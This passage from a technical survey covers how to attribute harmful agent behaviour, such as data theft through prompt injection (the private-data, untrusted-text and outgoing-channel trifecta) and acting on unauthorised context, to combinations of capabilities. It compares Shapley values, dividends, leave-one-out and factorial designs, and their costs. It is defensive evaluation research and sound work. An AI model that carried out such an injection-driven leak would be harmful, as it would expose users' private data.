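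In Lu and colleagues' teams with an orchestrator, leave-one-out ranked the agents much as the Shapley value did, with correlations of 0.78 to 1.00 for real and imagined removal. The earlier version found the same in MetaGPT's hierarchy, where the Product Manager was close to a veto player, an agent without which every coalition scores zero. Such a player explains part of the agreement, because it comes first in both rankings and the other agents' Shapley values come only from coalitions that include it. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in every coalition, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average.

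The agreement was much weaker on WorkBench, at 0.10 to 0.50, because some agents there were redundant. Two of them had the same role and tools, so removing either one changed little. Their Shapley values still included what they contributed to smaller teams.

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values also differ when an agent has redundant capabilities. In the data-theft example with two outgoing channels, leave-one-out gives 1 each to private data and untrusted text, and 0 each to email and web requests. The Shapley values are 5/12 each for the first pair and 1/12 each for the second, which ranks the capabilities in the same order. But a developer who read the zeros as "harmless" would miss that blocking both channels would prevent every theft.

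### Up from the bare agent or down from the full one

Leave-one-out starts from the full agent and removes one capability, whereas Harsanyi dividends start from the agent with every capability switched off and add capabilities. Interactions can also be measured from the full agent. Removing a set R of capabilities prevents harm of v(N) − v(N \ R), and the dividends of this function show how removals combine. The table gives the dividends for both adding and removing capabilities, for the data-theft example and for a second agent, which always reads private data and untrusted text and can send data through either of two channels.

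| Effect | Data theft, adding | Data theft, removing | Two channels, adding | Two channels, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each single capability | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each pair | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Triple | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Capabilities that are synergistic when added are redundant when removed. Data theft needs all three capabilities, so removing any one prevents it, and removing a second has no further effect. If there are two channels, either is enough for theft, so both must be removed to prevent it. When there are only two capabilities, the interaction from adding them and the interaction from removing them always have the same size and opposite signs.

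In agents with more capabilities, the size of an interaction can also differ between the two calculations, because the other capabilities are all off in one and all on in the other. In the 32-combination experiment, for example, the interaction of tools, reasoning and reflection was +0.174 with the other two components off and +0.057 with both on.

### An audit from three starting points

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent's actions depend on information that has no authority over them. It measures the same agents from the bottom, from the top and on average. In the introductory example, a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alice. The prompt contains Alice's address from a trusted directory, an old address from memory and a stranger's note that names someone else.

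Liao and colleagues wrote 250 of the experiment's 450 tasks and adapted the other 200 from two existing benchmarks. The players in each task were eight removable pieces of context. The researchers labelled each piece separately for three parts of the agent's next action (the tool and two of its arguments). A piece was "invalid" for a part if it had no authority over that part and suggested a competing answer. For example, a stale address is invalid for the recipient but not for the choice of the email tool.

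The value function was the host model's support for the correct answer:

v(S) = Σ ln[ qₜ / (1 − qₜ) ],

where qₜ is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of that answer when it sees only the pieces in S. They computed this for all 256 subsets on four open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Agents with closed models rarely reveal the probabilities that this score requires.

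For each starting point, Liao and colleagues took the 50 strongest interactions among sets of up to three pieces and calculated what share of their total strength came from invalid pieces. A set of three with one invalid member counted as one-third invalid. They then shuffled the labels 500 times to estimate the share expected by chance. The table shows how far the invalid share exceeded chance, and how well it predicted the effect of deleting the invalid pieces from the full context.

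| Starting point | Excess invalid share | Rank correlation with direct deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Empty context | +0.027 | 0.035 |
| Average over contexts (Shapley interaction index) | +0.027 | 0.077 |
| Full context | −0.004 | 0.239 |

Invalid information was over-represented in the interactions when other evidence was missing, but not when the context was complete. The excess was small, since chance would give invalid pieces a share of about 0.13, but it was consistent. The Shapley average was positive for every model on every set of tasks.

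One case shows why the starting point can matter so much. A user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an old preference in memory was for four. With the full context, Qwen3-4B booked two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorisation, it booked four, and when they also removed the old preference, it booked two again. The old preference caused no visible harm in the full context because the authorisation overrode it.

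This pattern, in which an error appears only when valid evidence is missing and invalid evidence remains, occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. The tasks deliberately mixed good and bad information, so the figure is not an error rate for deployed agents.

### Do the interactions measure authority?

An invalid piece also contains a rival answer, which may be why it interacts strongly with other evidence. The positive excess therefore doesn't show that models are especially sensitive to information because it is unauthorised. Liao and colleagues checked this by comparing invalid pieces with other pieces that resembled them in various ways. For this comparison, they counted the full strength of every set that contained such a piece.

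| Comparison pieces chosen to match | Share for invalid pieces | Share for comparison pieces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of individual effect | 0.345 | 0.268 | +0.076 |
| Concrete content, such as a name or number | 0.345 | 0.336 | +0.009 |
| Competing role in the same decision | 0.345 | 0.363 | −0.018 |

The difference shrank as the match got closer, and it reversed with the closest match. Rival answers seem to interact strongly whether or not they have authority. All three comparisons reuse the same scores, so a change in the prompt's wording could not have caused the reversal.

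A simpler experiment gave better evidence about authority. Liao and colleagues removed the invalid pieces from the context, added one statement, and changed only its label from trusted to untrusted. This changed the action in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct answer, and in 1.7% when it supported it. For competing statements, the untrusted label corrected a wrong action in 4.0% of cases and made a correct action wrong in 1.2%. The models therefore responded to authority, though imperfectly. Even with all the valid evidence present, a competing statement labelled untrusted lowered the support for the correct answer, so such information can have an influence despite the near-zero excess from the full context.

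Another experiment tested whether the interactions predict behaviour. It removed one valid piece of evidence, then compared the agent's action with and without the invalid pieces. The action changed in 24.6% of comparisons. A Shapley-based score predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.813 (the probability that the score ranks a random changed case above a random unchanged one). The size of the direct effect on the support score was a better predictor, at 0.849. Using both raised the AUROC to 0.868, so the interactions added a little information to the direct effect.

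Leave-one-out, which itself measures the effect of a deletion, also did best at identifying the answers whose support would shift most when all the invalid pieces were deleted. With Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the shift differed between high-scoring and low-scoring cases by 8.3 units of log-odds when leave-one-out was used to score them, and by 0.8 when the interaction share was used.

The choice of what replaces a missing piece mattered less on average. For 90 answers, Liao and colleagues replaced the missing text with a placeholder instead of deleting it, and the average invalid share barely changed, from 35.8% to 35.3%. But the share for individual answers changed by 7.4 percentage points on average, so an analyst investigating a single case should try both methods.

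### Screening larger contexts

The number of subsets grows from 256 for eight pieces to 65,536 for sixteen, so Liao and colleagues tested whether a first pass that takes little compute could find the eight pieces worth a full analysis. They added irrelevant text from old tasks to make contexts of 12 and 16 pieces. One method kept the eight pieces with the strongest individual effects, and the other also considered pairs. The table compares both methods with a reference that tested every subset of up to three pieces.

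| Pieces | Screening by | Subsets tested | Subsets in reference | Invalid pieces kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Single effects | 97 | 299 | 81.6% |
| 12 | Single effects and pairs | 135 | 299 | 92.0% |
| 16 | Single effects | 101 | 697 | 78.6% |
| 16 | Single effects and pairs | 193 | 697 | 87.8% |

Screening by pairs was clearly better, but this was a fairly easy test because the added text was marked as belonging to other tasks. Both methods would miss data theft. The three capabilities it requires have no effect when added to the bare agent alone or in pairs, so both methods would probably drop them. Screening down from the full agent would find all three at once, since removing any of them stops the theft, but it would miss redundant channels. A developer with the resources to do so should therefore screen both up from the bare agent and down from the full one.

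### The dispute over missing features

Researchers who explain machine-learning predictions have argued about baselines for years. Their problem is in one respect harder than switching off an agent's capability, because a model that scores loan applications, for example, usually can't run without the applicant's income. The analyst has to fill in the income using one of the methods described earlier, taking values from people who share the applicant's known features (conditional), from random people (marginal) or from one fixed reference case (baseline).

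Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen v. Different choices give different Shapley values, each of which satisfies the axioms for its own game. Sundararajan and Najmi objected most to the conditional version, because it can credit a feature that the model ignores.

In one of their examples, a model predicts y² and does not use x. Nearly all cases have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, with an average prediction of 2.5. The case to be explained has x = 5 and y = 5, so its prediction is 25. No other case has x = 5, so knowing x is enough to determine the prediction. The conditional method therefore splits the 22.5 difference from the average equally between x and y, giving x 11.25. On real diabetes data, the method gave non-zero values to seven features that a linear model did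 not use.

Sundararajan and Najmi preferred a fixed baseline. They proved that the resulting method is the only one that satisfies a longer list of axioms about the model, including that a feature the model doesn't use gets zero credit. The analyst must still choose the baseline, and they saw this choice as an advantage. For example, a rejected loan applicant can finish school but can't become younger, so a useful baseline keeps the applicant's age but changes the education.

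Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used the theory of causation to reach a similar conclusion about conditional values. Dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, and intervening on one input leaves the others unchanged. Conditioning instead updates the other inputs, as if the analyst had observed the feature in the world. They therefore recommended the marginal version. Their argument holds however the features influence one another in reality, because a program's inputs always cause its output.

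Suppose a model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case being explained. If the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%, their marginal Shapley values are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues disagreed, replying that the rarer value does more to explain why this prediction differs from the average.

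*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al.) calls the choice between conditional and marginal values "a catch-22", because conditional values require a model of how all the features are related, while marginal values require predictions for impossible cases. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone creates an input unlike any the model has seen, and the model's output may be meaningless. Others had already exploited this weakness by building discriminatory models that behave fairly on such artificial inputs, so that the explanation doesn't reveal the discrimination.

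*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argued that neither version is right in general, since marginal values suit someone who wants to know what the model uses and conditional values suit someone interested in the patterns in the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still described the debate as ongoing, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the link between model and game "a source of controversy".

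### When the off switch is real

Much of this dispute does not apply to agents. An experimenter who removes a tool is intervening, so the measured harm rates are already interventional, as Janzing and colleagues argue they should be, and nobody has to estimate a conditional distribution. The conditional version matters only when an analyst works from deployment records, where some capabilities nearly always occur together.

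A tool that the host model never calls can still legitimately receive a non-zero value, because its description is part of the prompt and may change what the model does. For example, in Wang and colleagues' test of published skills, models with no working tools complied less often with a harmful request when skills were installed.

Sundararajan and Najmi's main complaint applies fully here, because deleting a capability, replacing it with a stub and replacing it with a weaker substitute define different games, and the axioms don't determine which one to use. Their advice about the loan applicant also applies. If a support assistant has to read customers' messages, the experimenter should leave access to untrusted text on in every configuration. That access then gets no share of the blame for a data theft, so the experimenter should state which capabilities were always on.

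Impossible inputs are still a problem for agents, though a smaller one. An agent with file access and no email is ordinary, but nobody would deploy a team without its orchestrator or an agent whose instructions refer to a deleted tool. An experimenter can run such a configuration and measure its harm rate, but whether that rate should affect the attribution is debatable.

Kumar and colleagues also objected that Shapley values don't correspond to specific actions, because the effect of any one change is only one of many terms in the average. This objection applies to agents too. But a developer who can switch capabilities off can measure that term directly, and it is the right number for deciding whether to remove a single capability.

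Measuring only from the full agent also has a weakness, because a deployed agent sometimes lacks something it is supposed to have, such as when a database is offline or a search returns nothing. Suppose that in the flight booking example, the old preference causes an error only when the user's authorisation is missing. The effect of the old preference is 1 when measured from the empty start and 0 when measured from the full context, so its Shapley value is 1/2. If the authorisation is missing in 2% of real runs, the old preference causes errors in 2% of runs. The Shapley value would be the right estimate only if the authorisation were missing half the time.

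## How many agent runs the estimates need

The cost of an attribution experiment depends on the number of coalitions and the number of times each one is run. The number of coalitions doubles with each added capability, from 32 for five capabilities to 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Each coalition needs repeated runs because a single run shows only whether harm occurred that time. Most methods for reducing the cost come from research on explaining machine-learning models, where a single evaluation usually gives a coalition's exact value. These methods reduce the number of coalitions, but for agents the repeated runs needed to account for randomness are often the larger expense.

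### The standard error of an interaction

Suppose an experimenter divides N runs equally among all 2^n combinations of n capabilities. Each measured harm rate then comes from N/2^n runs and has variance σ² × 2^n / N, where σ² is the variance of a single run's outcome. If a run is harmful with probability p, then σ² = p(1 − p).

The average interaction of k capabilities (their Banzhaf interaction) is a signed sum of all 2^n harm rates, divided by 2^(n − k). Signs don't affect variances, so

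variance = 2^n × (σ² × 2^n / N) / 4^(n − k) = 4^k σ² / N,

standard error = 2^k σ / √N.

The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of capabilities. Every run contributes to the estimate of every interaction, with only the sign changing, so the same runs can be used to estimate all the effects of a given order. For example, with ten capabilities, measuring all 120 triples takes no more runs than measuring one.

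With an average harm rate of 5%, σ² is 0.0475, and a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires 76 × 4^k runs. For rarer harms, a standard error of 2.5 points would be too large to be useful, so in the table the standard error is always half the harm rate.

| Average harm rate | Standard error (points) | Runs for single effects | Runs for pairs | Runs for triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 304 | 1,216 | 4,864 |
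| 1% | 0.5 | 1,584 | 6,336 | 25,344 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 15,984 | 63,936 | 255,744 |

The number of runs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the harm rate. With a standard error of 2.5 points, an experimenter would detect a true interaction of 5 points only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 9,500 runs for an interaction among three capabilities.

Large interactions take far fewer runs to detect. If data theft occurs in 40% of runs with all three capabilities on and never otherwise, the average harm rate is again 5%, but the triple interaction is 40 points. With 304 runs, the standard error would be at most 10 points, so the interaction would be at least four standard errors from zero.

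The formula applies to averages over the other capabilities. A Harsanyi dividend uses only runs with those capabilities off, so most runs in a large factorial experiment contribute nothing to it. This is partly why the interval on the triple effect was wide in the 32-combination experiment, where the calculation used only eight combinations. An experimenter interested in one triple in one context can devote all 4,864 runs to its eight combinations, but those runs can't be used to estimate the effects of triples that include other capabilities.

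The formula also treats runs as independent. Repeating ten tasks hundreds of times gives a precise answer for those ten tasks, but it may not hold for others. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends running every configuration on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in task difficulty. Repeating each task still matters. In one of Jarmak's comparisons, one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run of five tasks. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035, and the task that had contributed most of the original lead showed no difference.

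### False findings among many triples

The same runs can measure all 120 triples, but testing them all produces false findings. If none of the triples interacts, a test at the usual 5% level will flag about six of them, and the chance of at least one false finding is over 99%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 120 triples, an estimate has to be 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2. At a standard error of 2.5 points, the smallest significant interaction rises from 4.9 to 8.8 points. Lowering it to 4.9 again would take about 15,800 runs instead of 4,864. In the 32-combination experiment, correcting for only the ten triples would extend the confidence interval for the largest triple interaction below zero.

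Working in two stages usually takes fewer runs. The experimenter picks the few strongest triples from a first experiment and tests only those on new runs. Testing five candidates requires a threshold of 2.6 standard errors. The new runs also give a less biased estimate of each interaction's size.

### What the runs cost

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour by coding agents, cost $1,224 to build. It produced 1,046 scored candidates using four host models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. About $320 paid for a model that proposed test cases, which an experimenter with a fixed set of tasks would not need. The rest paid for running the agents and judging the results, at about $0.86 per candidate.

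At $0.86 per run, measuring triples costs about $4,200 when the average harm rate is 5%, $21,900 when it is 1%, and $221,000 when it is 0.1%. A company could easily afford $4,200 before releasing an agent, but probably not $221,000 for every new version.

The cost of a run varies widely with the task and the host model. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent $23.20 on 270 runs with an inexpensive model, or about 9 cents per run. At that rate, the 4,864 runs would cost about $420. In *InferenceBench* (2026), where agents work for up to two hours, 12 runs cost between $70 and $1,650, so 4,864 runs would cost between $28,000 and $669,000. Even with the same host model, GPT-5.4, the average cost per task in *EvoMaster* (2026) ranged from $0.05 to $31.58.

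Stopping runs early can save some of this computation. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether an agent will succeed and ends the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. It greatly reduced the number of steps on three benchmarks while preserving the agents' success rates and rankings. But the system predicted task success, and stopping early could miss a harmful action at the end of an otherwise ordinary run. Stopping a run after harm has occurred avoids this problem, but it saves little when 95% of runs are harmless.

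### Sampling coalitions

With twenty capabilities, the experimenter can't test every coalition, but they can switch each capability on or off at random before every run. To estimate the average interaction of k capabilities, they subtract the overall harm rate from each run's outcome and reverse the sign of the result if an odd number of the k capabilities were off. They then average these values over all runs and multiply by 2^k. The standard error is almost the same as in the full experiment, so 4,864 runs are still enough for triples at a 5% harm rate.

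This works for Banzhaf interactions. The Shapley-based indices weight coalitions unequally, so they need other estimators.

Permutation sampling, the oldest of these methods, estimates Shapley values by averaging marginal contributions over a random sample of orderings instead of all n!. With ten capabilities, each ordering requires 11 coalitions and updates all ten values. The method is less efficient for interactions. For the Shapley interaction index, an ordering updates only the pairs whose members are adjacent, so 20 coalitions update 9 of the 45 pairs. For the order-2 Shapley-Taylor index, each ordering updates all 45 pairs but requires 56 coalitions.

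*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) uses each coalition to estimate every entry. It rewrites the index for each set S as a weighted sum of v(T) − v(∅) over all coalitions T. The weight depends only on the size of T and on how many members of S are in T. The method measures all of the smallest and largest coalitions if the budget allows, samples the rest, and divides each sampled value by its probability of selection. The estimates are unbiased, and their typical error halves when the number of samples quadruples.

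Because the estimate is a weighted sum, it stays unbiased when each v(T) comes from a single agent run. The method also requires no assumptions about high-order interactions. However, the weights can be large, and Thies and colleagues showed that the variance for Shapley interactions of order k can grow in proportion to n^(k − 1). For triples, going from ten capabilities to twenty could therefore require four times as many samples.

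In the third approach, regression, the analyst samples coalitions according to the Faith-Shap weights and fits all the entries at once by least squares. This requires at least as many different coalitions as entries. For twenty capabilities, that means at least 211 coalitions at order 2 and 1,351 at order 3, and a stable fit usually requires many more. Interactions above the chosen order have no entry, so in a small sample they act as extra noise.

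In tests with budgets of up to 16,384 evaluations, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling for the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. For Faith-Shap, regression was better on a language model with 14 words as players, but SHAP-IQ was better on artificial games with 30 players. Fumagalli and colleagues concluded that no method is best in every case. With 14 players, the largest budget equals the number of coalitions, so an experimenter with that many agent runs could try every configuration once.

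### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset of the configurations, so some effects become mixed, meaning that the data determine only their sum. A design's resolution, written as a Roman numeral, indicates which effects can mix. In a design of resolution R, an effect of order j can mix only with effects of order R − j or higher.

| Resolution | Single effects can mix with | Pairs can mix with | Triples can mix with |
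|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Triples | Other pairs | Single effects |
| V | Sets of four | Triples | Pairs |
| VI | Sets of five | Sets of four | Other triples |
| VII | Sets of six | Sets of five | Sets of four |

Identifying pairs therefore requires resolution V, and identifying triples requires resolution VII. For ten capabilities, the smallest standard designs have 128 configurations for pairs and 512 for triples. The saving is greater with twenty capabilities, where 2,048 of more than a million configurations are enough for triples.

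Ho and colleagues used a resolution IV design to study an agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. The agent had four optional components: document retrieval (R), a check that stops it from finishing with invalid files (S), a validator it can call while working (X), and notes on the simulator's vocabulary (M). M was on whenever an odd number of the other three were on. This gave eight of the 16 possible configurations: no components, each of the six pairs, and all four. The agent attempted each of 17 tasks three times in each configuration.

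Retrieval lowered the quality score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other component changed it by more than 0.011. The largest pair effect that can be calculated from the eight scores is −0.010, with a standard error of about 0.009. Even a more precise estimate would be ambiguous, because it is the sum of the R–S and X–M interactions. Ho and colleagues reported only the effects of single components, which suits the design. But they had argued for a factorial experiment partly because removing components one at a time can't reveal a pair that helps only in combination. Their eight configurations could show that some pair interacts but couldn't identify it.

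The same design would give a wrong answer for data theft. Suppose theft happens only when an agent can read private data (P), read untrusted text (U) and send data out (O), and always happens when it can do all three. The fourth capability is a calculator, which plays no part in the theft. Of the eight configurations, only the one with all four capabilities on contains P, U and O together. The theft rate is therefore 1/4 in the configurations with the calculator and 0 in those without it, the same as for P, U and O. The calculator wrongly appears to contribute to the theft because the design can't separate its effect from the three-way interaction between P, U and O.

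Users of these designs normally assume that such high-order interactions are negligible. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, the protocol for a trial of HIV care, used 16 of the 32 combinations of five components. This design mixed each two-way interaction with a three-way interaction, which the researchers accepted because their theory predicted no sizeable three-way interactions. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features*, a study of feedback to health workers, used 32 of the 64 combinations of six features. This resolution VI design could separate two-way interactions from three-way interactions, but not three-way interactions from one another. The assumption may be reasonable in those fields, but an experimenter looking for the lethal trifecta expects a large three-way interaction.

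Testing only a fraction of the configurations also doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. The standard error depends on the total number of runs, N, whether the experimenter spreads them over 1,024 configurations or 128. With ten capabilities, 4,864 runs already allow four or five in every configuration, so there is little reason to mix any effects. Fractions save money mainly when each configuration is expensive to set up, for example when switching off a skill means training another model.

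### Sparse methods and tree models

Other methods use mixing deliberately and then separate the effects afterwards. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few interactions matter, even if nobody knows which. They describe the value function by its Fourier coefficients, one for each set of players. These have the same sizes as the functional ANOVA components when each player is on half the time. SPEX finds the large ones in three steps:

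1. Test coalitions in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into 256 groups and measures only the sum of each group.
2. Repeat the tests with some players flipped. If a group contains just one large coefficient, the pattern of sign changes in its sum identifies the set of players, by the same mathematics that corrects errors in digital messages.
3. Subtract the coefficients found so far and look again at the remaining groups.

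SPEX can handle about 1,000 players and reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that leave out interactions. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. But at the paper's settings it needs roughly 10,000 coalitions even for ten players, about ten times as many as exist. Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when the interactions are not sparse.

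In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many evaluations. They tested random coalitions, fitted decision trees to the results, and calculated the Fourier coefficients from the trees. Their budgets were 2 to 8 times n log₂ n, which is 66 to 266 coalitions for ten capabilities and 173 to 691 for twenty.

The trees work well when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large coefficient for a set comes with large coefficients for its subsets. In two tasks, this was true of more than 80% of the relevant subsets. Data theft is also hierarchical, although its only dividend is the triple's, because the Fourier coefficients of P, U, O and their pairs are as large as the triple's. A harm that occurs when exactly one of two components has been updated is not hierarchical, and since neither component has an effect on average, splitting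 on either one first does not improve the tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy.

Thies and colleagues' tree-based method, ProxySHAP, can also correct the trees' mistakes. It uses the SHAP-IQ approach to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors, then adds them to the trees' own interactions. The correction makes the answer exact once every coalition has been tested, whereas the trees alone can still leave it biased. In small samples, however, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of samples is far above n^(k − 1). For interactions among three or more players, they found that it helps mainly in smaller games.

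On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. None of the datasets involved agents, and the coalition values were exact rather than estimated from runs. If an agent causes harm in 5% of runs on average, running 266 coalitions once each would yield about 13 harmful runs, far too few to fit a tree with three-way interactions. An experimenter would have to repeat the coalitions or sample many more, which would again take thousands of runs.

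### Harms that need many capabilities

All of these methods become less reliable as a harm needs more capabilities, because the coalitions that cause it become rarer. If each capability is on half the time, a random coalition contains all r capabilities a harm needs with probability 1/2^r. The largest ProxySPEX budget for twenty capabilities is 691 coalitions. If the harm is certain whenever all r capabilities are on, about 86 of those coalitions would be harmful when r is 3, and about 11 when r is 6. When r is 10, probably none would be, and the agent would appear safe. The harm would also lack the sparsity that SPEX needs, since it would have 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size.

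The number of runs needed depends heavily on how coalitions are sampled. ProxySHAP normally draws the size of the coalition first, with every size equally likely, and then the members. A coalition then contains all r capabilities with probability 1/(r + 1). For six capabilities this is 1/7, compared with 1/64 if every coalition were equally likely, and for ten it is 1/11, compared with 1/1,024. Testing small sets first, as Liao and colleagues did in their screening, would probably miss a harm that requires all r capabilities.

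Starting from the full agent and removing one capability at a time often takes fewer runs than a factorial experiment. Suppose an agent with ten capabilities causes harm in 5% of runs, and the harm needs six of those capabilities. In a balanced factorial experiment, only one run in 64 has all six on, so estimating the six-way interaction with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes 64 × 76 = 4,864 runs. Removing each capability in turn and running the agent 104 times without it takes 1,040. If the removed capability was irrelevant, the chance of seeing no harm in 104 runs is 0.95^104, or about 0.5%, so seeing none is strong evidence that the harm needed it. This would identify all six, unless the agent has a substitute for one of them.

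## Whether the attributions guide mitigation

A developer who wants to make a deployed agent safer needs two numbers for each set of capabilities, S, that they might remove. One is the fall in harm,

v(N) − v(N \ S),

which we can call the removal effect of S. The other is the usefulness lost, u(N) − u(N \ S), where u could be the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. The removal effect of a single capability is its leave-one-out score. It depends on only two configurations, whereas Shapley values and interaction indices draw on many others, so a correct attribution can still point to the wrong fix.

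### When attributions match removal effects

In the data-theft example, removing any one of the three capabilities prevents every theft. Each has a removal effect of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3, so both measures rank the capabilities equally, and the choice of which capability to remove depends on how useful the assistant remains without it. Suppose an inbox assistant completes 90% of its ordinary tasks with all three capabilities, 75% if it can't send messages, 30% if it can't read strangers' mail and 5% if it can't read private mail. The developer should remove the ability to send messages, but no attribution of the harm could show this, because such attributions don't measure performance on ordinary tasks.

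A capability's removal effect is the sum of the Harsanyi dividends of every set that contains it. Its Shapley value is the same sum with each dividend divided by the size of its set. The two are therefore equal when capabilities don't interact, but when a harm needs many capabilities, each of them has a large removal effect and a small Shapley value.

Ranking capabilities by Shapley value can reverse their order by how much harm removing each one would prevent. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 40% of runs, which requires only a deletion tool, and steals data in the other 60%, which requires all three parts of the trifecta. The deletion tool has a Shapley value of 0.4, and each part of the trifecta has 0.2. But removing the deletion tool prevents harm in 40% of runs, while removing any one part of the trifecta prevents it in 60%.

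### When the highest Shapley value is the wrong target

Redundancy causes larger errors. Consider an agent that always reads private data and untrusted text. In 90% of test runs, it leaks data if it can send email (A), or if it can write to a folder (B) and publish that folder on the web (C). In the other 10%, it deletes the wrong file if it can delete files (D). The harm is therefore 0.9 if A is on, or if B and C are both on, plus 0.1 if D is on.

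The capabilities A, B and C can be added in six orders. A completes the leak in four of them, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley values are 0.6 for A and 0.15 each for B and C. D has the lowest Shapley value, 0.1, but it is the only capability whose removal alone lowers the harm. If only A is removed, the agent can still publish the folder, and if only B or C is removed, it can still send email.

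The table compares the true removal effects with those an analyst would predict by adding up each index's entries. C behaves like B.

| Removed | True fall in harm | Shapley values | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Faith-Shap, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 |

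The order-2 indices do better than the Shapley values, but they still rank removing A alone or B alone above removing D alone. At order 3, both indices predict every removal effect exactly, because no set of more than three capabilities has a nonzero dividend here.

Testing single removals can also fail. A developer who repeatedly removed whichever capability lowered the harm most would remove D and then stop, with the harm still at 0.9. Greedy selection fails in a similar way on data theft.

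### Breaking every route

The agent's dividends are 0.9 for {A}, 0.9 for {B, C}, 0.1 for {D} and −0.9 for {A, B, C}. The first two correspond to the two routes to a leak, and the negative dividend is the usual correction for double counting. To stop the leaks, a developer has to block both routes by removing A and at least one of B and C.

Safety engineers use the same reasoning in fault-tree analysis, which works out the combinations of component failures that can cause an accident. A minimal cut set is a combination that is enough to cause the accident and contains no unnecessary failures. Preventing at least one failure in every minimal cut set prevents the accident. For an agent, each route is a minimal cut set, and the best mitigation is to remove the set of capabilities that breaks every route with the least loss of usefulness. The developer has to measure that loss for the whole set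 rather than add up the losses from removing each capability alone. If writing to the folder is useful only for publishing it, for example, removing B and C together loses no more usefulness than removing either one.

Only the smallest sets with a positive dividend are routes. If any one of three channels is enough for a leak, each channel has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and all three together have +1. The last value is a correction, not a fourth route. Measured dividends also contain noise, and a real route leads to harm in only some runs. The developer should therefore use the dividends to choose candidate sets, then measure v(N \ S) for each.

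A developer can also find a route-breaking set without calculating dividends. They switch off all the removable capabilities, then restore them one at a time, most useful first. If harm appears when a capability returns, they switch it off again. Restoring A, B, C and D in that order leaves only B on, because A leaks data by itself, C leaks data together with B, and D deletes files. This requires testing one configuration per capability. If no capability ever lowers harm, restoring any of those left off would bring some harm back, so none was removed unnecessarily. But a different order might find a smaller set or one whose removal loses less usefulness, and each configuration needs enough runs to reveal a rare harm.

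### Evidence from task performance

Several studies have tested whether attributions identify the right part of an agent to remove or improve, but they measured task performance, not harm. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided three skills into 9, 10 and 11 steps of written instructions and ran an agent with every subset of each skill's steps, on three tasks per subset. In a scheduling skill, a rule for when to consider a different machine had a Shapley value of 0.116. In a skill for writing offer letters, a sentence about why Word splits up text had a value of −0.019.

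They then removed steps in each method's order of importance. Performance fell faster with the Shapley ranking than with leave-one-out, scores for each step alone, or random order. But the removal curves show the average success over all subsets that lack the removed steps, including subsets with hardly any steps left, so they don't show how the full skill performs with only those steps removed.

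This favours methods that average over subsets. After one removal, the curve falls by exactly half the removed step's Banzhaf value, and a step's Banzhaf value is usually close to its Shapley value. For the agent with capabilities A to D, the same kind of curve would show the harm falling from 0.61 to 0.28 when A is removed, although removing A from the full agent does not change the harm. Leave-one-out was also at a disadvantage because three tasks per subset allow only four success rates, so there are many ties.

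Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *What Is a Skill Worth?*. They estimated Shapley values for the parts of skills on four benchmarks, with 16 to 49 parts per skill and GPT-5.5 as the host model. They deleted parts from the full skill, lowest value first, and measured performance on separate tasks after each deletion. The Shapley ranking preserved performance best. The area under its performance curve was 0.026 higher than with leave-one-out, 0.049 higher than with a language model's judgments and 0.082 higher than with random deletion, and all three differences were statistically significant.

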